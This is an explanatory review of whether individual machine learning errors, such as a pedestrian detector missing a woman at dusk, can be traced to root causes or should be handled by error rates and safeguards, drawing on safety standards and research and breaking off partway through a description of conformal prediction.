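# Can the cause of a single machine learning error be found, and when should errors be treated as irreducible?

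## What a prediction error is and what finding its cause would mean

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. Programmers write the learning procedure, but not the rules that the finished model applies. Such models sort images, answer questions and help to drive cars, and all of them sometimes give wrong answers. An engineer can look for the cause of a wrong answer, or accept that some answers will be wrong and rely on measured error rates and safeguards. Safeguards are parts of the system that detect wrong answers, block them or limit their harm, without explaining them.

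Suppose a car has a camera and a pedestrian detector, a model that draws a box around each person in an image. At dusk, a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb beside a parked van. The detector draws boxes around two other people but not around her. This is a prediction error, a single output of a trained model that differs from the correct answer for that input. A model's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong on a stated population of inputs, such as all the people within 50 metres of the car on town roads at dusk.

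An engineer could suspect at least six causes. The people who labelled the training images may have overlooked figures like hers, so the model learned to treat them as background. The training set may hold too few dusk images. The training run may have turned out badly by chance, because training starts from random numbers and takes the images in random order. The camera may have blurred the frame. The scene may be ambiguous, with her coat and the van forming one dark patch. Or the fault may be in ordinary software, such as a routine that resizes the image before it reaches the model.

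All of these explanations are plausible. *MobileOcc* (2025), which presents a dataset for mobile robots, reports a manual check of person detections on 300 frames. At night the detector missed a larger share of the people present, but most of the boxes it drew were still correct, so misses outnumbered false alarms. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) suggests that weaker results in low light may come from hard cases among the labels, the general difficulty of the task, or both. Labelling problems are hard to separate from difficult scenes. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) shows a person who is hard to label because of low visibility, and discusses a labelling rule under which cyclists count as pedestrians once one foot touches the ground. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists more causes, including differences between training data and real use, and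 shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that only tends to accompany the right answer.

### How a detector learns, and why it has no specification

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, trained 44 detectors by a fairly typical procedure. They started with street images in which people had drawn a box around each pedestrian. A neural network, which is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called weights, produced boxes for the same images. A formula measured how far these were from the human-drawn boxes, and an algorithm adjusted every weight slightly in the direction that reduced the difference. Training ran for up to 50,000 rounds, each using a batch of eight images. The researchers then kept the version of each network that scored best on a separate set of images.

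Feifel and colleagues counted a person as found if the detector produced a box with a confidence score above a chosen threshold, and if that box's overlap with the human box exceeded half of the area that the two covered together. The network may therefore have registered a person who was scored as missed. For example, the detector in the car may have placed a box on the woman with a confidence of 0.4 when the threshold was 0.5.

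In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a wrong output to a line of code, compare that line with the specification and correct it. A trained model has no such line and no such specification. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, write that data rather than instructions determine a learned component's behaviour. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined what this means for the main safety standard for car electronics. The standard assumes that somebody has fully specified what each component should do, but nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. The training set is used in place of a specification, and it is always incomplete. Partial rules exist, such as that no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, but that rule only helps to reject false alarms and would never have found the woman. Some of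 the standard's checks, such as the ban on using one variable name for several purposes, have no counterpart in a network.

Engineers can specify how often a machine learning component must be correct. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) requires a detector to find stop signs in 95% of the frames where one stands within 80 metres. He derives the figure from the number of missed signs allowed for the whole vehicle per 1,000 miles. A detector that misses a sign in one frame has made a prediction error but may still meet this requirement.

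### The counterfactual test

A root cause is a condition that helped produce an error and whose removal would have prevented that error and similar ones. The natural way to look for one is to change one suspected cause, hold the others fixed, and check whether the error disappears. This is called a counterfactual test. In the dusk case, testing each suspected cause requires a different change.

| Suspected cause | Change that tests it |
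|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Correct the labels of similar figures and retrain |
| Too few dusk images | Add dusk images and retrain |
| Unlucky training run | Retrain on the same data with new starting weights and a new image order |
| Blurred input | Give the same model a sharp image of the same moment |
| Ambiguous scene | Supply more information, such as an infrared image, to a model that can use it |
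| Software fault | Correct the code and replay the recording through the same model |

The definition requires more than a change that makes the box appear. Shifting the image by a few pixels might do that, but it would not make the next woman in a dark coat any safer.

Holding the rest fixed is also hard when a test involves retraining. Salay and colleagues point out that training again on an unchanged dataset can produce a different model. If the engineer adds 5,000 dusk images, retrains once and the new model detects the woman, the reason may be the added images or chance variation between training runs. Reusing the old random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) doesn't settle this, because the added images change the order in which the network sees everything else. The engineer needs to train many models on each dataset. Suppose that 60 of 100 models trained on the old data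 miss her, and 10 of 100 trained with the extra images do. The shortage of dusk images clearly makes a miss more likely. It is less clear whether the shortage caused the miss in the one model that was on the road, since 40 of the models trained on the old data detected her.

Comparing error rates, like retraining, can show that a condition causes errors without identifying which ones. The detector in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. If the two groups were otherwise alike, being hidden would account for at least 24 of every 27 misses in the hidden group, but nobody could tell from the rates which 24. The groups also differed in distance, with the hidden pedestrians farther from the camera on average.

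Some systems also give different results from one run to the next with the same weights and the same task. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran one coding model twice on 980 tasks at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove chance from the model's choice of words, and 113 tasks still passed in one run and failed in the other. Anyone applying the counterfactual test to such a system should first rerun the system with nothing changed.

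### Two sufficient causes, or a hundred small ones

Even with perfect control over every condition, the test can give the wrong result. Suppose the frame was so blurred that no detector trained on sharp images would have found the woman, and the training set had so few dusk images that the detector would have missed her even in a sharp frame. The detector would still miss her if an engineer only sharpened the frame or only added dusk images, so testing one condition at a time would suggest that neither caused the error. This is called overdetermination, which means that more than one sufficient cause is present. To rule it out, an engineer has to test combinations of conditions, and six possible causes make 63 combinations, including each cause on its own.

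Philosophers discuss a related puzzle in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, retells it for robots. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, yet hardly anyone would deny that she broke it. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of an actual cause handles this by letting the investigator hold other facts fixed. Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause.

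Ko applies the definition to a small simulation. A robot drives at one metre per second towards a person two metres away, and it fails if it comes within 0.3 metres of them. One component detects the person and calls for braking, but a suppressor blocks the braking while the robot has a task to do. A drive accelerates the robot whenever it slows below full speed and is otherwise idle. The robot reaches the 0.3-metre limit after 1.7 seconds, and the suppressor is the cause. If the suppressor is repaired, the robot starts to brake, but this activates the drive, which works against the brakes. The robot settles at half speed and still reaches the limit, after 3.3 seconds. Repairing the suppressor prevents the failure only if the drive is held idle.

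Halpern's framework also grades causes. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k counts the cause itself plus the fewest other components that the investigator must change or hold fixed before the failure depends on it. A cause that passes the simple counterfactual test scores 1, the suppressor scores 1/2, and a cause with ten backups scores 1/11. Ko designed his three-component example himself and did not test it on a real robot. It still shows that correctly identifying what caused a failure may not be enough to repair it, because a fix here must also deal with the drive, which did nothing in the incident.

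The other difficulty is that a miss can have many contributors, none of them decisive. Suppose the detector gave the woman a score of 0.30 against a threshold of 0.50, and that ten minor conditions (a little blur, a little glare, a few careless labels and so on) each lowered it by 0.03. Removing any one raises the score to 0.33, and removing six raises it to 0.48, so the detector still misses her. Removing any seven raises it to 0.51, and she is detected. By the formula above, each condition has a responsibility of 1/7, which is accurate but gives the engineer no reason to start with one rather than another. The problem is extreme for training examples, since thousands of images may each have moved the weights slightly. Methods exist for estimating each example's share, with mixed results.

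Accident investigators in other fields reached a similar conclusion long ago. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a workshop report on aviation and computer security, recommends looking for "contributing factors" instead of a root cause, because aviation has removed its single points of failure and the accidents that remain come from combinations of factors. NASA slides quote the former astronaut James Bagian calling root cause "a bad term." Looking for causes is still useful because in some cases, the workshop report adds, correcting any one factor might have prevented the outcome. Such cases are the opposite of overdetermination and much easier to repair.

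### Three meanings of "irreducible"

People who give up on finding a cause often call the error irreducible. They can mean three quite different things.

In statistics, irreducible error is the part of expected error that no model could remove, given its inputs and how the task is defined. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with attempts to predict teenagers' school grades from data that stopped at age nine. One boy, Charles, had a predicted average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, in a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games there. Nothing recorded by age nine could have distinguished him from a similar child who worked upstairs. A standard formula splits expected error into irreducible error and learning error, which a better model, more data or better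 training could remove. Lundberg and colleagues stress that irreducible error depends on the task, so a new learning method can't lower it, but changing the outcome or the inputs can. If the woman's pixels match those of an empty patch of shadow, no detector can be right about both, though an infrared camera might tell them apart.

This makes "irreducible" an awkward label for a single miss. A detector that drew a box on every dark patch would have found her, but it would also have made the car brake for shadows. No model can get all the identical-looking cases right, so irreducibility is a property of the group and applies only loosely to her case.

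Training randomness is a different source of error. Models trained on the same data can differ because they start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses a collection of 1,000 copies of one small image classifier that differ only in their random seed, with a record of which test images each copy got right. An engineer can use such a record to distinguish images that nearly every copy gets wrong from images that only a few get wrong. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models, results from repeated runs of one recipe varied by roughly twice the uncertainty that researchers usually report, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. An error caused by training randomness is avoidable in the sense that another run would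 have avoided it. It feels irreducible because attributing it to the seed leaves nothing to repair, and another seed may get a different case wrong.

Finally, an error can be too expensive or disruptive to remove, even when its cause is known. Salay and colleagues judge that for the most safety-critical functions, more and better training data alone are unlikely ever to bring the error rate low enough, because no collection of images can cover the variety of possible scenes. They recommend redundant detectors and other safeguards instead. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 would have detected a woman who scored 0.4, but it would also have caused more unnecessary braking. Whether removing an error is worthwhile depends on the budget and the harm a missed detection would do, and the answer can change from one year to the next even if the model stays the same.

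### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers' vocabulary clashes with the statistical one. Their usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to judge what the cause is. A fault can lie dormant until something activates it, and many errors never lead to failures.

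In the dusk case, the shortage of dusk images is a fault that lies dormant during the day. The car's list of nearby objects omits the woman, which is an error in the car's state. The car fails if it drives on, but not if the detector finds her two frames later and the car brakes in time. A prediction error is therefore a failure of the detector and an error within the car, which may or may not cause the car to fail. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows a different standard, in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is the form it takes in the software, so errors come before faults.

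The distinction between random and systematic failures matters most for the argument over causes. Schäbe (2025) quotes both definitions from IEC 61508, the parent standard for industrial safety systems, in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation, such as wear that makes a relay stick. Nobody can predict the individual event, but its rate may be predictable. A systematic failure, such as one caused by a programming mistake, has a deterministic link to a certain cause, and only a change to the design, the process, the operating procedures or the like can eliminate it. Khlaaf holds that software failures are systematic, and that measuring them as though they were random doesn't help anyone find the design problems behind them.

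The dusk miss is not clearly either a random hardware error or a systematic one. Nothing wore out, and the same weights given the same image will normally miss the woman again, which looks systematic. However, Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, warns that not every reproducible failure is systematic, and in this case nobody has yet identified the cause that a redesign would remove. Schäbe adds that systematic failures also occur at random times, because the environment triggers them, a point both camps can use. A fixed detector on a road with unpredictable pedestrians will have an error rate, but that rate will hold only as long as the mix of scenes stays the same. ISO (2024), in its specification on AI in road vehicles, lists "output insufficiencies" separately from systematic errors and random hardware errors. This gives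 the dusk miss its own category but doesn't settle whether anyone should look for its cause.

There are three main views on that question. The first is that every error has a cause that a careful enough investigation can find, and that removing the cause is the only real protection against a repeat. The second is that some share of outputs will be wrong whatever anyone does, so engineers should count errors and contain them with safeguards. The third is that a single error seldom has a cause worth naming, but an error group often does. An error group is a set of errors that share a describable feature, such as dark clothing at dusk.

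## The view that every error has a cause that can be found

The weights of a trained network stop changing when training ends, unless its makers let it keep learning in use. Once the weights are fixed, the same input always produces the same response, so a response that was wrong once will be wrong every time, as Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper on a runway-sign detector for aircraft. People who think that errors have findable causes start from this repeatability. An engineer who has the frame in which the detector missed the woman at dusk can run it again and get the same miss. She can then sharpen the image, lighten the coat or erase the van, and see which change makes the detector find the woman.

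### When the same question gets different answers

Language models seem to be a counterexample, because they often give different answers to the same question. Some of this variation is deliberate. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program then picks one at random. But *WatchPoint* found that results can vary even at temperature 0, when the program always picks the most likely token.

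*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why a model can answer the same prompt differently at temperature 0. The company's researchers gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and in "New York City" in the other 8.

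The researchers found that the answers varied because a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds up numbers. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. The order of addition matters because computers round their results. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The answer about Feynman therefore depended on how busy the server was. When the researchers rewrote the routines to add in the same order whatever the load, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate test on a smaller model.

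This supports the view, because variation that looked like chance had a specific cause, and removing the cause removed the variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from this and similar work that exact reproducibility of large models is an engineering problem that takes resources to solve, and that no fundamental limit prevents it. A reproducible model can still be wrong, but it gives the same wrong answer each time.

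AI agents, which are language models that call tools and act on the results, are harder to replay. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that handles a refund dispute. The agent's output in each round is determined by its weights, the text it receives, the token-picking procedure, the state of the random number generator and the numerical details of the hardware. But the agent also reads a live order database and a clock, and fixing the random seed doesn't stop the database from changing. An engineer can replay the agent's mistake only if somebody recorded the tool results, the retrieved documents and the assembled prompt when it happened. Even those records may not be enough if another company hosts the model, because the customer usually can't control the serving conditions.

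### The objection to random-failure measures

Safety engineers make a separate argument that doesn't depend on replaying anything. Delseny and colleagues note that ISO 26262, the car-electronics standard, covers both random and systematic errors in hardware but only systematic ones in software. Similarly, according to Pai, aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and instead require a more rigorous development process where a failure would do more harm.

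Khlaaf, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in March 2023, applied this reasoning to AI. A typical software failure is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access a shared variable at the same time. Counting how often this happens doesn't show where the mistake is. Khlaaf also considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety by counting failures. She describes machine learning models as non-deterministic, so her argument doesn't depend on their outputs being reproducible.

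The claim of infeasibility is the weaker half of this. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, agree that software fails systematically and that learned components do too. They still assign probabilities, because some faults will remain and engineers can estimate how likely the world is to activate them. Pai's formula makes the point exactly:

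Pr(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The term 1(x) equals 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs. For a given x, 1(x) is fixed, so the only randomness is in which inputs occur. Suppose a car's detector always fails on two kinds of scene and never on any other, and these make up 0.5% and 0.2% of the scenes the car encounters. Its failure probability is 0.7%, although the detector does nothing by chance. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) would even let an AI system use part of the budget that safety standards allow for random failures.

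The other half of Khlaaf's objection is stronger. The 0.7% figure is a sum of terms, so it doesn't show which two kinds of scene the detector fails on. A team with only the total might buy a second camera when the problem was a batch of bad labels.

### From cause to hazard

People who hold this view need an account of the steps that lead from something an engineer can change to a wrong output. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts the older chain of fault, error and failure to trained models.

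Burton's chain starts with a cause in the training data or the model's design, such as a shortage of dusk images. The cause leaves the model with a lasting weakness, called an insufficiency, which in the dusk case might be poor detection of dark figures against dark backgrounds. The weakness has no effect until a triggering input exposes it, as when the woman steps out beside the van. The model then makes an error and draws no box. If later processing, such as a plausibility check or a comparison with radar, doesn't compensate for the error, the car may take the unsafe action of driving on, which creates the hazard. Burton leaves it to the existing standards to cover faults in the software and hardware that run the model.

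The paper applies the chain to a pedestrian detector. The detector must find each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, accurately enough to avoid a collision, and engineers have to choose N and the other limits for each vehicle. These are some of the entries in Burton's analysis, in plainer words:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure in design | Measure in operation |
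|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence values | Uncalibrated scores | Rescale the scores | None listed |
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the input | Train on deliberately altered images | Certificates of robustness |
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of generalisation | Incomplete specification, too little oversight | Balance the training set | Compare with other sensor data |
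| False alarm | Lack of generalisation | Shift in the kinds of input | None listed | Detect unfamiliar inputs |

Engineers can follow the chain forwards, from suspected weaknesses to the errors they might produce, or backwards, from a failure found in testing to its causes. The view that every error has a findable cause depends on working backwards, which Burton recommends but does not demonstrate with a case. The last row is also a problem for this view, because the analysis lists a cause but offers no way to remove it and relies on a safeguard instead.

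The automotive standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), has a similar chain. It covers hazards that arise from insufficiencies in a system's specification or performance, rather than from broken parts. It calls the third link a triggering condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) defines this as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Examples could include dusk, glare or a person behind a van.

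The right remedy for an error can depend on its cause, as two examples in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) show. In one, a car misses a stop sign because somebody has placed a pattern in the scene that fools the network. The underlying weakness is brittleness, and possible remedies include training on such patterns or combining several sensors. In the other, the car misses a stop sign because nothing like that sign was in the training data, and one possible remedy is a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs. The output is equally wrong in both cases, so a team that looked only at the output couldn't tell which remedy it needed. This is probably the best practical reason to investigate an error's cause.

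Diagnosis can also determine which standard applies. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor problems by root cause. Under ISO 26262, a light detector that has lost sensitivity is a random hardware failure, and a crash in the sensor's built-in software is a systematic fault. Scattering of the signal by particles in the air falls under ISO 21448. Some problems fall partly under both standards, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside.

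### Failure mode analysis of a training pipeline

Burton's chain begins with causes in data and design, which come from people's work. Manufacturers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to examine such work. A team lists the ways each step of a process could go wrong, along with the causes and effects of each failure. The team then rates each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number. For example, a shortage of dusk images rated 9, 6 and 5 would score 270 and take priority over a problem that scored 60.

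*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, applies this to a training pipeline of eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model. At the first step, a request can take so long that the model trains on images from the wrong season, and the suggested remedy is to write the season into the request. At the fifth step, preparing the data, poor handling of missing values can bias the model, and the remedy is a standard cleaning procedure. After a failure on the road, engineers can check the completed form for a step with inadequate controls and update the form with what they learn. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes a similar analysis that also covers agents, with failures such as tool timeouts, changed interfaces and unclear rules about when a person should step in.

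Khlaaf opposes using FMEA on AI systems, and so disagrees with people who share her view of software failures. She argues that the method looks for defects in single components and assumes that these components fail at random, so it misses failures that emerge from the whole system. Schmitt and colleagues partly avoid this problem by analysing the development process rather than the network. But they leave a proof of concept to future work, so it is unknown whether their form would lead engineers to the right step after a real failure.

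### What determinism leaves open

Determinism guarantees that every error has a complete causal history, but not that the history contains a short, removable cause. Someone could in principle build a detector by tossing a coin once for every possible image and storing the results in a table. This detector would be deterministic, and each of its errors would be reproducible and traceable to a particular toss. Yet studying one error would tell an engineer nothing about how the detector would classify any other image.

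Trained networks usually give similar outputs for similar images, but determinism doesn't guarantee this. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that safety depends on assuming that an input between training examples should get a response between their labels, and that some algorithms have trouble with this. Even where the assumption holds, the full history of a miss is very long. In the pedestrian detectors that Feifel and colleagues trained, up to 400,000 image presentations helped to set the weights. All of them are part of the history of any one miss, but few could count as a root cause.

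Burton accepts that a complete specification is unattainable in all but the most trivial uses of machine learning. Without one, an investigator may have only the model's errors as evidence that it is faulty.

An investigator might describe the insufficiency by writing that the detector "generalises poorly to dark clothing at dusk", and mean only that it missed a woman in dark clothing at dusk. One row of Burton's table comes close to this by attributing a lack of robustness to sensitivity to minor changes in the input, which is nearly the same thing. Such a phrase becomes an explanation when it leads to a prediction that nobody has checked yet. For example, if the investigator predicts that the detector will miss 30% of people in dark coats at dusk but only 5% of the same people in light coats, engineers can collect new images and test this.

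Holders of the view can fairly reply that a company can specify how it gathers and labels its images, even though nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyses the case of a pedestrian hidden behind parked vehicles and derives the rule that the training data must contain labelled hidden areas. Anyone can check a dataset against this rule without waiting for an accident. If a company's plan called for 10% dusk images and the training set contains 2%, the dataset is faulty by the company's own written standard, whether or not the detector ever missed anybody. The National Academies list several faults that such a check could expose, including gaps in the data, missing or badly placed bounding boxes, and misleading cues. In one case, a system for telling bears from dogs treated background snow as evidence of a bear.

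The reply justifies looking for faults in the data and the process, but it supports a weaker claim than the original. Large datasets nearly always contain flaws, so an investigator who looks for one will usually find it, and may then blame it for an error it did not contribute to. Only a counterfactual test can show whether the flaw caused the error. The National Academies and Burton, whose work best supports this view, are more cautious than its slogan. The National Academies expect that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect". Burton concludes that safety arguments for machine learning will need statistics on the remaining failures, and that these statistics must be backed by causal knowledge, because a measured failure rate depends on how often the triggering conditions occur.

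## The view that errors should be counted and contained

An investigation of the dusk miss can begin only after the car has failed to detect the woman, so whatever protects her that evening has to work without a diagnosis. It might be a radar that detects a solid object in the road, or a rule that slows the car when the image is dark. People who favour counting and containing errors start from this point. They accept that errors have causes, but hold that a team can make a system safe enough by measuring how often the model is wrong and limiting the harm a wrong answer can do, and that neither task requires explaining each error.

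Engineers already treat hardware this way. An engineer who buys relays with a known failure rate adds up the rates of all the parts and checks that the total stays below the system's limit. She doesn't closely examine every relay that sticks, but she does investigate if relays start to fail more often than the supplier promised.

### A share of the failure budget

Jens Braband of Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland extend this to learned models in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that most machine learning amounts to fitting a function to data, much as a statistician fits a line to points. The fitted line depends on which points are in the sample, so its parameters and the decisions based on them are uncertain. A learned model therefore has a failure probability, and the system's allowance for dangerous random failures has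 to cover it.

The allowance comes from IEC 61508, which grades safety functions from safety integrity level 1, the lowest, to level 4. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency stop, each level limits the probability of failure per demand. Braband and Schäbe cite limits of 0.1 for level 1 and 0.0001 for level 4. They suggest that at level 1 a designer might allot 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the learned model.

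IEC 61508 marks artificial intelligence as not recommended from level 2 upwards. Braband and Schäbe argue that this entry concerns AI that reconfigures a control system after a fault, because such reconfiguration would make the system unpredictable. They consider a model that performs the control function itself acceptable if its behaviour is predictable in a statistical sense.

That condition is hard to meet, because a fit can look good and still be wrong. They illustrate this with four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. The usual summary figures agree across all four to at least two decimal places, so an assessor who saw only those figures would approve all four. Yet only one dataset suits a straight line. In another the points follow a curve, in a third a single outlier pulls the line away from the other points, and in the fourth a single distant point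 determines the slope.

### The two-class example

Braband and Schäbe work through the budget for a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured number, X. Each class follows a normal distribution, with its own mean m and standard deviation σ. The system answers "left" if X is at most a threshold z, and "right" otherwise. Suppose that calling a "left" object "right" is dangerous, while the opposite mistake is only a nuisance. The probability of the dangerous error is

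α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L) / σ_L)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and the subscript L marks the values for "left" objects.

Nobody knows the true mean and standard deviation, so the system has to estimate them from examples. Say it has measured 100 "left" objects and found a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. If these were the true values, a threshold of 13.3 would keep α at 0.05. But the sample may have come from a population with a higher mean or a wider spread. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each estimate with a pessimistic confidence limit, chosen so that the true value lies beyond it with probability γ. Two estimates enter the formula, so the budget becomes

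α + 2γ = 0.05

and they split it into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. For the 100 measurements, the pessimistic mean is 10.46 and the pessimistic standard deviation is 2.38. The threshold has to rise to 15.1.

A higher threshold makes the dangerous error rarer and the nuisance error more common. The table shows how many "right" objects the system would get wrong at each safety level. It assumes that these objects have a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 2, that half of the limit goes to hardware, and that the rest is split as above.

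| Level | Limit per demand | Model's share | "Right" objects misclassified, true values known | "Right" objects misclassified, values learned from 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 46% | 98% |

At level 4 the learned system would call nearly everything "left", which is safe but useless. More examples would bring the 98% down towards 46%, but only a better measurement could bring it below that.

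Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes normal distributions. They also note that treating γ as the probability that a true value lies outside its limit requires a Bayesian reading, with a suitable prior. No comparable formula exists for a network with millions of weights. As a research challenge, they pose the much smaller problem of making a safety argument for a classifier of points on a plane when the process that generated the points is unknown. They write that if nobody can solve it, at least some types of AI can't be used for safety-related tasks. Service experience can't easily replace such an argument, because they say level 4 requires 300 million failure-free hours.

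Until somebody meets the challenge, the budget's proposers see two ways to avoid the heavy assessment. A company can use AI only where its errors do no serious harm, or it can have a simple conventional system check every dangerous decision and block the bad ones. The budget alone is therefore not yet a working method for large networks, and its proposers fall back on containment.

### Error rates in the specification

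Delseny and colleagues take a similar position in a white paper from French aviation, rail and car companies. They argue that current software standards, which address only systematic errors, don't fit learned components. They also argue that a system's specification should include the model's acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware.

An error rate measured on images is of little use until someone converts it into a failure rate on the road. In the white paper's example, a detector gets one obstacle in 1,000 wrong. In a city, where the car meets an obstacle every minute, that is 0.06 failures per hour, or one every 17 hours. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, it is one failure every 1,000 hours. Missing a pedestrian may kill them, while a false alarm causes needless hard braking, but the usual training formulas penalise both errors equally. Delseny and colleagues discuss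 weighting each error by its expected harm.

A fault tree is a diagram that combines the probabilities of lower-level events into the probability of a system failure. It can include a model's failure probability without treating it as a hardware failure. In the fault tree for the aircraft system with the runway-sign detector, Pai enters "insufficient" model performance as a separate event from random hardware failures. This works because the calculation doesn't depend on why the model performed badly.

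### What the standards ask about unexplained errors

Published accounts of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, mostly describe targets and safeguards. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the specification assumes that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and probabilities for the AI component. The same paper objects that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that the specification covers lack of explainability and that its recommended measures include redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation. These three measures do not explain individual outputs.

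The specification does mention causes, but they are causes of weaknesses. In Hawkins's worked example, each detailed requirement must trace back either to a safety requirement, assumption or critical scenario, or to a possible influence on a weakness or its root cause. Teams must also analyse known weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and report them to the designers of the rest of the vehicle, who can then add safeguards.

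The international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces, comes closer to an explicit rule. When a model gives an unsafe output, "a careful analysis is done of the causes" and the recovery process is specified. The passage concerns unsafe outputs, and many wrong answers are not unsafe. For assurance before deployment, the report calls explainable AI "a future solution" and mainly suggests indirect evidence, such as how the team chose its data and ran its tests. It also says that extending the assumptions behind random hardware failures to AI is relevant but relatively novel.

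This guidance leaves a good deal unsettled. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on the report, Ladkin (2024) says that how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical uses is an open question. A team that followed both documents would count most errors and investigate the dangerous ones.

### Declining to answer

The easiest safeguard is selective prediction, in which the system answers only some inputs. A classifier usually gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. The system accepts the top answer if its score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it passes the case to a person or uses a cautious default. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

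Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 road signs and gets 50 wrong.

| Threshold | Signs answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 850 | 17 | 85% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1% |

A threshold of 0.95 removes 44 of the system's 50 errors, and nobody needs to know whether blur, bad labels or an unlucky training run caused them. But the system then leaves 400 signs unanswered, including 356 it would have read correctly. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who or what handles the unanswered signs.

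Selective prediction suits classifiers better than detectors. If the detector gave the woman at dusk a score of 0.4, the car could slow down for any score between 0.2 and 0.5. But if the detector registered nothing where she stood, the car would have no score to compare with a threshold.

### Conformal prediction

A threshold chosen by eye comes with no guarantee. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee by letting the system give several possible answers at once. Delseny and colleagues point out that it works with any model that outputs probabilities and doesn't require retraining, but needs a separate set of labelled examples for calibration. In a common version, an engineer follows these steps.

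1. She chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 10%, and sets aside 99 labelled images that the model has not trained on.
2. For each image she computes a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
3. She sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. In general, with n images and a failure rate of a, it is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.
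4. For each new image, the system returns every label whose strangeness score is no higher than the cutoff.

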